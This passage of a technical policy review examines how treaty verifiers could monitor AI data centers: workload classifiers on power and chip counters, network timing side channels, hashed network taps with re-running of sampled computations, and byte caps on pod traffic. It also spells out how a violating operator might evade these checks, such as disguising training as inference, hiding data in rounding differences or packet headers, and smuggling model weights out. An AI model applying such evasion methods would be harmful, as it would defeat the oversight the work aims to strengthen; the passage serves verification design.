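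Even 43 percent is about 14 times the false alarm rate for innocent work. One chip produces 2,880 windows a day, so at these rates disguised work would set off about 1,200 alarms a day and innocent work about 90, and a verifier could easily tell them apart. But the 43 percent is an average over three variants of the disguise. If the classifier nearly always misses one variant, the violator will choose that one, and watching for longer won't help.

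A disguise can also leave traces in the power drawn by the rest of the machine. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the AI chip's reported power with the power measured at the wall socket. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some disguises, because the main processor was being used to disguise the AI chip's activity.

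They regard energy as the signal that an evader would lose the most by suppressing. Computing gradients by working backward through a model takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it forward, so training on a given text takes about three times as much as inference on the same text. The physics is correct, but a power meter does not record how much text the chip has processed, so a chip that trains on a third as much text per hour can draw the same power as one doing inference. The violator then needs more time or more chips, and the important question is how much more a good disguise requires.

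The sources disagree on that point, and neither side has measured it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a violator could imitate many such signals with modest losses, for instance by making training about 20 percent slower. That figure is a judgment made in 2024 without an experiment. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that dilution and idle time would make disguised training uneconomic at the largest scale, but they leave measuring the performance penalty of their most successful disguises to future work. Their tests also used at most eight chips in one server and covered only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard software framework. An evader who rewrote the chip's low-level programs might do better.

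All these results assume that the prover cannot falsify the readings. The counters are on the prover's own chips, so without secure hardware a violator could report false numbers instead of disguising the workload.

### Baselines recorded during supervised runs

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make imitation harder. The operator runs its most common approved workloads while an inspector, with temporary access to the code, confirms what is running. The inspector records power draw, network activity and similar measurements, and uses them to train a classifier for that site. Afterwards the inspector needs only the measurements, unless they drift from the approved pattern or the operator introduces a new kind of work, in which case the inspector reviews the code again.

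This has two advantages over a general classifier. The examples come from the operator's own chips, models and software, so the verifier does not have to assume that data from other systems will generalize. Evasion is also harder, because a disguised run must match one approved service on one type of cluster rather than just resemble inference.

The method reveals less to inspectors than permanent access to the code would. A model should produce nearly the same power readings whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the inspector can record the baseline with harmless data. The operator still has to reveal the code at the start and after every major change. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. They also acknowledge that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they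 are shown is the code running on the chips.

Nobody knows how many baselines a site would need. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the same model would produce similar enough readings on 16 chips and on 128 to share a baseline. If each setup needs its own, and operators change their serving software every few weeks, the inspectors' temporary access could become almost permanent. Scher and Thiergart still estimate that the method could be ready in under two years.

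Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might find a way to do an approved workload in fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical signature. If better software let a service do the same work in four fifths of the time, the operator could repeat the old pattern on part of the site and have a fifth of its chip time free for something else. The verifier therefore has to check both the pattern and how much useful work the chips delivered. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a prover might calculate the expected signature from a model of the workload, which could reduce the number of supervised recordings.

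Recent experiments test related ideas on the electric current that feeds a chip. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learns only from the declared work and needs no examples of training or evasion, so, unlike the general classifier, it doesn't depend on someone having thought of the disguise in advance. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training.

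Both studies use five-second recordings. The study of declared workloads counts a recording as training only if it contains at least one complete step, and leaves partial steps out of its detection rates. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 6.2 seconds per step, so on a strict reading of this rule, no five-second recording of that run would have qualified. Detecting training of very large models will require longer recordings or a method that works on partial steps.

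### Timing on the links between chips

Timing experiments on chip-to-chip links come from security research, which aims to expose leaks that a spy could exploit. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user of a shared server could work out what another user was running. Their spy program repeatedly copies a small block of data over an NVLink connection and times each copy. The copy takes longer when the other user's program is sending data over the same link. Even a four-byte transfer by the other program added more than 10 percent to the delay, so the delays show how that program's traffic changes from moment to moment.

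The spy can sometimes also read Nvidia's own counters, which give the bytes received on each link and include everyone's traffic. This works only if the system lacks an Nvidia driver update that can restrict access to the counters, or if the spy can switch to an older driver.

Zhang and colleagues recorded 18 applications 50 times each. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. The classifier learned from 80 percent of the recordings and had to name the application in the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

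F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has an F1 score of 72 percent. This is slightly below their average of 75 percent because a large gap between precision and recall lowers F1. Random guessing among 18 applications would score about 6 percent.

The table shows the best F1 score in each setting. One machine had Nvidia P100 chips, and the other, rented from Google's cloud service, had V100 chips.

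| Chips running the application | P100, timing only | P100, timing and byte counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and byte counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 95% | 89% | 89% |
| 8 | 82% | 91% | 73% | 85% |

With eight chips, adding the byte counters raised the best score from 82 to 91 percent on one machine and from 73 to 85 percent on the other, so the counters evidently contain information that the delays do not. The counters made no real difference with four V100 chips, and the simplest of the three classifiers did much worse with them on the P100 machine.

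Zhang and colleagues did not test a classifier that used the counters alone, which would have been the most useful test for choosing between byte counts and packet timing. A score of 90 percent would have suggested that the timing was nearly redundant, while a score of 40 percent would have shown that the classifier relied mostly on it. Their counters also differ from the ones in treaty proposals. The spy read them in quick succession, which produces a detailed curve of traffic over time, whereas a treaty monitor might report one total per hour.

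Other features of the experiment limit its use to a verifier. The set of applications was closed, so every test recording came from one of the 18 that the classifier already had examples of, whereas a violator would be running something else. All ten neural networks were small by current standards and all were training, so the experiment did not compare training with inference. The chips belong to the two generations before the A100, and Zhang and colleagues left newer versions of NVLink, including the switches that connect many chips at once, to future work. Scores on the V100 machine also fell as more chips took part, from 97 percent with two to 73 percent with eight, which is discouraging for applying the method to a pod of 72.

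### Encrypted traffic in federated learning

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) examines packets directly rather than delays on a shared link. It studies federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. This pattern resembles DiLoCo on a very small scale. In the experiment, a laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer trained models over Wi-Fi. An eavesdropper at the access point could not read the encrypted traffic, but recorded the size, direction and arrival time of every packet.

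The aim was to tell whether a model was a convolutional network (CNN), which mostly processes images, or a recurrent network (RNN), which processes sequences such as sensor readings. An update takes about four bytes per parameter, so larger models send more data. In the experiment, CNN traffic came in large, widely spaced bursts, while RNN traffic was more regular.

Shuvo and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of roughly five minutes and built two classifiers. One used summary statistics for the whole window, such as the number of packets per second and the spread of packet sizes. The other used what they call packet-level features: a histogram of packet lengths, plus the size and timing of the first and last packets. A third program combined the two classifiers' outputs. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1, with a range where two versions of the third program gave different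 results. In the "unfamiliar" rows, the test included kinds of model absent from the training data.

| Task | Summary statistics | Packet-level features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize CNNs, familiar models | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.99 |
| Recognize RNNs, familiar models | 0.95 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recognize CNNs, unfamiliar models | 0.80–0.93 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.91 |
| Recognize RNNs, unfamiliar models | 0.89–0.92 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.88 |

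In every row, the coarser features scored higher than the finer ones. Combining them helped with familiar models, but with unfamiliar models the summary statistics alone usually did as well or better. The summary statistics include the distribution of packet sizes, which requires a record of individual packets, and a byte total for the whole window would contain far less information, so these results do not show that byte counts are enough. They suggest that the finest detail is the least reliable part of the evidence, since its scores dropped furthest when the models were new and varied a great deal from one test to the next.

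Scores improved as recordings lengthened to about four minutes, held steady until about seven, and then declined as the windows began to mix several rounds of training with idle time. A verifier applying the method to a data center would have to find the right length again for every kind of model and cluster. The experiment included no language models or inference, and it ran on a private Wi-Fi network with three devices.

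### Traffic from a working cluster

No published experiment appears to have tested whether packet-level features can distinguish training from inference in traffic from a real AI cluster. The claim that a verifier needs such features therefore rests on reasoning and on results from other settings.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the nearest test in *LLMPrism*. They work with a Huawei cloud platform that rents out chips for training, and they wanted to find out, without looking inside customers' jobs, why some ran slowly. The platform's switches already copy packet information to a separate server, which produces a list of flows with the source, destination, start time, size and duration of each transfer.

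Their method first groups chips that exchange data, since chips in different jobs don't need to communicate. It then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. It found 19 separate training jobs in one minute of traffic from 2,880 chips, and the customers confirmed the result.

The next step is to work out how each job divides its model. Chips that hold different layers pass activations in transfers of constant size, while chips that hold copies of the model synchronize gradients in larger exchanges, which the system splits into transfers of various sizes. Jiang and colleagues used this difference to classify the communicating pairs in five jobs with 1,024 chips each. They classified 96 percent correctly from one minute of data, and all of them after correcting for noise. They also used the pauses between gradient exchanges to reconstruct the timing of each training step to within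 0.3 percent.

A single-chip classifier leaves open how many chips are working on one model. These results, which come from production equipment, bear directly on that question. A total for the whole pod cannot answer it. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese training cluster, found that the switches' byte counters added together the traffic of every job in a pod, so a second job running at the same time inflated the figures for the first.

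Finding the jobs, however, required only knowing which chips exchanged data with each other. The grouping step ignores when they did so and in what pattern, so a byte counter for each pair of machines would provide enough information for it without recording any packets. Only the later steps, which reveal how a job works inside, needed sizes and timing.

Every job in these tests was a training job, and the customers were not hiding anything. The method also assumes that copies of the model exchange gradients at the end of each training step, as they do in ordinary training. In DiLoCo, hundreds of steps may pass between exchanges. If a violator used a low-communication method like this, the training run might look like several small, unconnected jobs for most of the day.

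Some evidence suggests that training and inference would differ at this level. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, logged the transfers between chips for several models. Answering eight queries with DeepSeek V3 on 16 chips took more than 600,000 operations in which chips add up their partial results. Training used the same type of operation, so the type alone would not distinguish it from inference, but its transfers were much larger because they carried weight updates. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* similarly describes inference messages as small to medium in size and sensitive to delay. Gupta and colleagues took their data from modified software on the machines, where each operation has a label. They did not try to recover the same information from packets on a cable, and they did not build a classifier.

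### Why traffic patterns change

A classifier learns the habits of a particular system, and data centers change those habits all the time for ordinary reasons.

For example, a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the messages its chips exchange grow with the number of requests. If a server goes from 8 requests at a time to 32 during the evening peak, each message becomes about four times as large, with no change in the model or the kind of work. Anyone using a rule that recognizes inference by its small messages would need to know the batch size.

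Congestion changes timing even when the data stays the same. Jiang and colleagues describe an hour when some switches on their platform slowed to 30–60 gigabits per second from the usual 100–180. A 15 GB exchange takes one second at 120 gigabits per second and three seconds at 40. A timing classifier would receive a different timing pattern, while a byte counter would record almost exactly the same total. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) reports success in recognizing models from encrypted traffic but leaves more varied network conditions to future research.

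A classifier can do worse on hardware it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on a single consumer chip, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips. When they trained it on eight chip models, it scored at least 99.4 percent on the ninth. Training on a range of chips seems to solve this problem for coarse readings of power and memory. Nobody has shown the same for network timing, where the layout of the links matters as much as the chip.

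Software changes may be the hardest to keep up with. Developers keep looking for ways to send data while the chips are computing, which fills the pauses in traffic between training steps. They also compress what they send. Shuvo and colleagues list compression as a possible defense against their eavesdropper, along with padding packets and sending updates at random times. They expect padding and random timing to use bandwidth and cause delays. Compression may have no added drawback for a violator, since low-communication training already depends on it.

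A verifier could retrain the classifier whenever something changes, but this requires fresh labelled examples from the site, so inspectors would again need access to the code. A prover that plans to cheat could also influence the classifier during retraining by making its supervised workloads look unusually varied, which would widen the range of patterns that count as normal. Byte totals have fewer of these problems because they depend on how much data the chips must exchange, which congestion or a new switch barely changes.

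### What timing reveals about the prover

Detailed timing data is useful to a verifier but also valuable to a rival. For privacy reasons, customers on the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied do not tell the provider how they divide their models among chips, but one minute of flow records was enough to recover this information. In a treaty between competing states, it could be an engineering secret that the inspectors' government would want to know.

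Model architecture can leak in the same way. Shuvo and colleagues present their classifier as an attack, and point out that the type of model often indicates the type of data, such as images or sensor readings. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) shows that changes in bandwidth use over time can expose a model's confidential structure without packet records, even when the addresses of the data are encrypted. A byte counter that reports thousands of times a second therefore reveals far more than an hourly total, and is much closer to a packet record.

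Packet-level monitoring could also put users' privacy at risk. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 percent of an AI assistant's encrypted responses from the lengths of the tokens, and inferred the topic of 53 percent. The same survey reports that *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* achieved 97.7 percent balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the models) in identifying which model had sent a reply. Those experiments used traffic between a service and its customers. In the pod designs, the traffic crossing a pod's boundary also consists of requests and answers, so a packet-level monitor there could record the same patterns.

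Operators can hide some of this by sending tokens in batches or padding each packet to a fixed size. This would protect users but also remove some of the features a classifier relies on. A verifier could not easily tell whether an operator had done it for privacy or concealment.

A prover also cannot know how much information a packet log will eventually reveal. An agreement might allow the verifier to run only one particular classifier on the log, but once the log is outside the prover's control, someone can analyze it again with better methods. A log that reveals only the type of workload today may reveal the model's design in a few years.

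## Recording content instead: hashed network taps and re-running

A record of the traffic's content would give a verifier more direct evidence of what a chip is computing than packet patterns do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes recording enough to identify every forward pass (each run of data through a model), then rerunning a random sample of the computations to check whether the prover described them truthfully. With evidence that specific, a verifier could in principle check almost any rule about how a data center uses its chips.

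Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features built into chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance without the rest. Taps are attractive because states could add some versions to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until engineers solve several open problems. One is how to use the data that a cluster's chips exchange to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared work.

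### What a hash commits the prover to

A 256-bit hash function turns any amount of data, from a one-line message to a one-terabyte model, into a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a hash to the data, or to find different data with the same hash. The prover can therefore hand over the hash without handing over the data, and cannot substitute other data later.

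The verifier could still guess the data, hash the guess and compare the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues consider a service that sends each token in its own message, with one hash per message. If the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the rest of the message is predictable, the verifier can compute 200,000 hashes in advance and look up every token of every answer. Longer passages are much harder to guess. A chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could try about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets at a time would make guessing impractical.

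### From the tap to the re-run

The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. In Cankaya's feasibility study, the tap also adds a timestamp. In the system overview, the two parties instead each record when a hash arrives, because a compromised tap could hide a message in the last digits of its timestamps. The prover keeps the data and a list of the requests and answers that each hash covers.

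Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. One prompt produces a 120-token answer and another a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier later picks that hash, the prover gives a secure facility both prompts, both answers and the token positions. The facility checks this data against the hash, runs the declared model on the two prompts, and rebuilds the 150 packets. If the rebuilt packets produce the same hash, the declared computation accounts for the traffic.

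Hashing packets in larger groups means fewer hashes to store but more work for each check. The facility would have to recompute only a token or so per check with one hash per packet, but a month of computation with one hash per month.

The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

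According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would expose misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent probability, however large the site is. For a site with 100,000 H100 chips, 0.1 percent of a year's computation is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one eightieth of a 10²⁶ threshold. This assumes that each record represents a similar amount of computation. More importantly, the formula applies only to records, and hidden work that never crosses a tapped link leaves no records to check.

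Cankaya would put the facility inside the prover's data center, cut off from other networks. It would contain at least three small clusters: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and no result leaves until they agree on it. The clusters can use fast commercial AI chips that nobody fully trusts. A simple trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot pass the check by repeating it.

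A failed check does not always mean the prover cheated. A prover that cannot supply data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, the parties must investigate the facility. Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations to future work, but the parties would need them before making thousands of checks.

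### A gateway without jointly trusted chips

A prover would worry that the verifier's tap was sending out secrets along with the hashes, and a verifier would worry that the prover was altering the hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but rival states would struggle to agree on one, because attackers can modify a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope can hardly detect.

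The "Secure Gateway Device" designed by Cankaya and colleagues does not need such a chip. It uses optical splitters, simple glass components that divert part of the light in a fiber into a second fiber. A splitter on the outgoing link gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes from its own data and would notice any extra bits. The prover's equipment also resends the hashes on a fixed schedule, so their timing cannot carry a message. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment changed nothing.

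The gateway, which sits where traffic enters and leaves the site, also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. A prover that secretly trained a model on the site could try to smuggle it out this way. Packet headers have fields the sender can set freely, such as port numbers, and the sender can also vary the order and timing of packets. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two parties generate together, and releases packets in a fixed order with fixed timing.

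Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. The only test they report is a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. It is less clear whether the complete gateway would withstand a determined attack, and Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists to try attacking it.

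### What taps cost and what they miss

The table gives Cankaya's cost estimates as a share of the cost of the whole data center.

| Where the tap sits | What it records | Coverage | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | Requests, answers, logins | All traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Datasets, models loaded or saved | All traffic, as hashes | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.75% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients, activations, KV cache | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
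| Copper links inside a rack | Activations, partial results | None at present | No estimate |

Tapping the outer boundary is cheap because so little traffic crosses it. Even if a site with 200,000 chips had 100 times as much traffic there as its customers generate, the parts would cost about $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion. For storage links, Cankaya gives the lower range in the main text and the higher one in an appendix. Judging by the itemized prices, the higher range seems to include new transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light.

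Traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link between pods. An optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a processor that hashes or stores the data. The prover cannot predict which link will be sampled, and a single captured set of gradients is distinctive enough to compare with the declared training run. The equipment would cost about $25,000 for each 256-chip unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's cost of about $12 million. Costs rise at lower levels of the network, where operators may have to replace transceivers whose light is too weak to split.

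These estimates cover parts only. They leave out guards and cameras, and the facility for re-running is a separate expense.

Copper links are harder to tap than optical ones. Inside racks such as Nvidia's NVL72, chips communicate over copper cables, which are cheaper than optical fiber over short distances. A glass splitter can copy light without interrupting it, but no equivalent exists for electrical signals at these speeds. A copper tap would have to receive the signal, correct the distortion from the cable, and send it on. Current equipment that does this adds about 60 nanoseconds at each hop, on links where delay directly slows the computation. The alternative is to copy the data inside the rack's switch chips, but only the manufacturer can redesign those. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach production.

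Larger racks will make this gap more serious. Cankaya thinks Nvidia's planned 576-chip rack could train from scratch a model that would count as frontier in April 2026. Taps on optical links, like byte meters between pods, miss whatever happens inside a single unit.

Supply could also delay a worldwide system. Cankaya takes the world's current stock to be the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which would need about 58,600 optical switches at one per 256 chips. The 100 million expected by 2027 would need about 390,000. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023.

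### What re-running can establish

Re-running can show which model produced an answer. Suppose an operator declares that it serves an approved model but serves a more capable one of the same size. The two services could send almost the same number of bytes. But when the facility gives the sampled prompts to the approved model, the answers will not match the record.

The same evidence would help detect reinforcement learning, which looks the same as serving customers in a byte count. Software in the facility could recognize the training tasks from the recorded content. Each new version of the model would also have to reach the pod over a tapped link, and the prover would have to declare it or fail to explain the traffic. This would work without limiting the size of the update.

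More generally, a verifier could require the prover to account for everything that leaves a pod. Cankaya wants almost all outgoing data to follow from what went in and from the declared model and software, so that the facility can reproduce it. Even a tiny unexplained message would then be suspicious. But data centers also send out temperature readings, fault reports and other data that nobody can reproduce from the inputs. An agreement would have to restrict these or give them a rigid format, and Cankaya does not yet know how much of this traffic real sites produce.

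A violator who trained a model entirely inside one rack would still leave no record of the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the chips had no time left for hidden work. This requires a reliable way to estimate how much work the chips could have done, which researchers are still developing. But the violator would eventually have to use the model. Serving it on the site would produce answers that the declared model could not reproduce, and moving it elsewhere would require getting it past the gateway.

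### Results that do not repeat exactly

A common objection to re-running is that the same model, given the same prompt, can produce slightly different numbers each time. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the facility tolerates small differences, a violator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with good statistical checks, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the violator controls every answer and all the chips are busy.

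*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the differences are mostly predictable. In its experiments on unmodified inference software, results matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the prover would need to log just one additional number per forward pass.

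The exception was atomic addition, an operation in which different parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this problem only in certain routines for models with weights stored as compressed integers. For one such model, Qwen 3 8B, results were repeatable unless Cankaya switched off the default routine.

The facility may not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding in several Nvidia chips, and it reproduced their results for Qwen 3 4B exactly. This is strong evidence that exact re-running is possible, but the model has only 4 billion parameters, most of the tests covered individual parts of it, and Cankaya has not optimized the program for speed. The experiments also covered only inference, and re-running a sample of a training run could bring other difficulties.

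Exact results might also reveal whether the prover had added undeclared requests to a batch, since the batch size affects the rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the software was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An extra request in such a batch would not change the other answers, so this check would miss it.

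Lucid Computing objects that developers would also have to remove other sources of randomness from their models and the surrounding software, such as steps that finish in an unpredictable order. Recording the batch size does not solve that problem. If the packets are stored, the facility does not have to reproduce how the network software divided the data, but it still has to repeat the computation that produced the data.

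### Secrets and encrypted links

Lucid's most serious objection is that auditors and AI companies would both have to trust the facility with model weights and users' messages. The verifier needs neither to check a byte cap. Cankaya responds by keeping the facility on the prover's site and showing the verifier only hashes and brief verdicts. This reduces the risk, but the verifier's own programmable computers would still process the weights and messages, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A malicious cluster could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would need to limit how many such disagreements they tolerate.

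Nuclear arms control has a partial precedent. A system called CIVET analyzed radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed. But CIVET had one narrow task and simple hardware, while this facility would have to run large language models and new inspection software.

Cryptography might eventually make the facility unnecessary, because a zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 checks would take one chip about 30 days, which is practical if many chips share the work. But much larger models would take longer, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

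Encryption is a smaller obstacle for now, because the prover can supply the keys unless a trusted execution environment seals them inside the chip. Cankaya says that Nvidia is moving toward this kind of encryption on its internal links, but that Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their AI chips. An agreement could ban encryption with sealed keys on tapped links, but this would remove a protection customers have against a dishonest operator. Cankaya argues that the taps would replace some of that protection by exposing an operator who copied customers' data out of the site.

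### Byte caps first, re-running later

Lucid presents its byte cap as the first phase of a plan that ends with taps and re-running. It acknowledges that re-running, if done correctly, would give stronger guarantees than the cap, but argues for starting with the cap mainly because the cap could be in place sooner. Standard network equipment can limit traffic without capturing its content, and a cap doesn't require anyone to build a re-running facility, deal with rounding or agree on who may handle model weights. The second phase would then cover the training inside pods that the cap misses.

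This order makes sense partly because a cap slows a violator immediately, while re-running can reveal a violation only after it has happened. But the first phase is less ready than it appears from the comparison, because Lucid's untested design also needs guarded sites, a new kind of router and changes to how AI companies serve their models.

Cankaya proposes a different sequence, with hashed taps at the outer boundary first, taps on storage links within months or a year, and sampling between chips over several years. The two plans are compatible. A capped pod sends so little data that hashing all of it would be easy, and a verifier could start collecting hashes before the re-running facility was finished. The hashes would remain useful as long as the prover kept the data. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take at worst 1,260 petabytes of storage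 a year, or about €22.5 million worth of disks, which is less than 1 percent of the site's cost. Once the facility opened, the verifier could also check work from the first phase, and a prover who had deleted the data would fail the challenge.

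## Setting the limit and trusting the meter

A byte cap can come before re-running only if both parties accept the number and trust the meter. Supporters consider this the easy part. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that interconnect limits have the advantage of a simple design that gives attackers little to work on and requires very little trust. A byte total is one of the simplest things to measure on a network. But estimates of how much data an honest text service sends per chip differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and a correct total covers only the cable the meter is attached to.

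### How much traffic is innocent

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB per second for 72 chips, or 20 KB per second per chip. Cankaya estimates 96 MB per second for 256 chips, or 376 KB per second per chip, about 19 times as much. The size of the gap is surprising because both estimates start from DeepSeek's models.

It comes from two assumptions that pull in opposite directions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow two bytes per token. Cankaya allows 250, based on OpenAI's streaming format, in which the message that delivers the single word "Hello" is 228 characters long. On its own, this would make Cankaya's figure 125 times as large. But Cankaya also assumes less output from each chip. DeepSeek reported 14,800 output tokens per second for a server of eight chips, and Cankaya has 26 of the unit's 32 servers generating answers, which gives 385,000 tokens per second, or about 1,500 per chip. Sarbakysh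 and Moskvin assume 10,000. The two effects multiply:

(250 ÷ 2) × (1,500 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 19

The higher values together give 2.5 MB per second per chip, or 180 MB per second for a 72-chip pod, which exceeds even Lucid Computing's loose cap. This is an extreme case, because many of a service's tokens arrive in prompts, where tokens are not wrapped individually.

Operators can change the packaging much more easily than the speed. Besides adding the labels outside the pod, they could put 20 tokens in each message. That would cut the average to about 15 bytes per token and the traffic of Cankaya's unit to about 6 MB per second, though users would see answers appear in small jumps.

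Two bytes per token is also optimistic because of packet overhead. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes on the wire, according to *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of bench tests by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification prototypes. If the 72-chip pod sent each token in its own packet, it would use 60 MB per second instead of 1.4 MB. To get near two bytes per token, it has to pack many users' tokens into each packet. The agreement must also define what the meter counts. If it counts only the contents of packets, a prover can hide data in the headers, so counting everything on the wire is safer, even though it raises the measured traffic of honest services.

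A generous allowance for packaging also lets a violator hide traffic. The labels around each token are mostly predictable, so a prover could leave them out, restore them outside the pod and send model updates in their place without changing the byte count. In Cankaya's unit, this would free about 95 MB per second. At the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for a 405-billion-parameter model would take about two minutes to send.

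Clymer's fleet average in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, 20 KB per second for a rack of 100 chips, is the lowest estimate. It divides Google's 480 trillion tokens a month among roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, including any that were training models or idle. (The post's figure of 12 billion tokens per second for each rack is evidently a slip for about 6,200.)

The table compares the estimates with the proposed caps, which apply in each direction, on the same scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their cap on two-chip servers, but the table applies it to the 72-chip pod in their traffic estimate.

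| Estimate or cap | Chips | Whole pod | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: Clymer, fleet average | 100 | 20 KB/s | 0.2 KB/s |
| Cap: Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Cap: Clymer | 100 | 100 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Cap: Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 | 1 MB/s | 14 KB/s |
| Traffic: Sarbakysh and Moskvin, busy text service | 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 20 KB/s |
| Traffic: Cankaya, text with web formatting | 256 | 96 MB/s | 376 KB/s |
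| Traffic: Lucid Computing, prompts full of images | 72 | 30–60 MB/s | 420–830 KB/s |
| Cap: Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1,700 KB/s |
| Cap: BIS's 2023 example | 256 | 1 GB/s | 3,900 KB/s |

The three tightest caps are below the traffic of a busy text service, even at two bytes per token. Operators of such a service could stay under them only by compressing their tokens or running the chips more slowly. Lucid's cap is high enough for every service in the table, but it leaves a text-only pod with much unused capacity that a violator could fill.

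A per-chip cap also becomes looser as pods grow. Honest traffic rises with the number of chips, but an update to a given model is the same size whether 72 or 256 chips compute it. If the larger pod processes more text per step instead of finishing its steps sooner, it needs no more bandwidth for training than the smaller one, but its cap is 3.6 times as high.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the verifier start with a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits (125 KB to 1.25 MB) per second and negotiate if the prover can show an unusual need. But the prover has an incentive to exaggerate its needs and could pad its traffic during a demonstration. The verifier would do better to agree with the prover on a compact format for tokens and then calculate the most the hardware could process, which is roughly how Lucid set its cap.

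### Getting a model through the cap

The 70-billion-parameter model in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second. Lucid's 6 TB model would take 69 days at that rate, and 13 hours at 125 MB per second.

Thirteen hours is tolerable for an operator who changes models every few months, but less tolerable after a crash. Lucid's example pod has 4 TB of fast storage, too little for the whole model. Even if the operator filled that storage with part of the model, a pod that lost power would have to fetch the other 2 TB over the capped link, which takes more than four hours.

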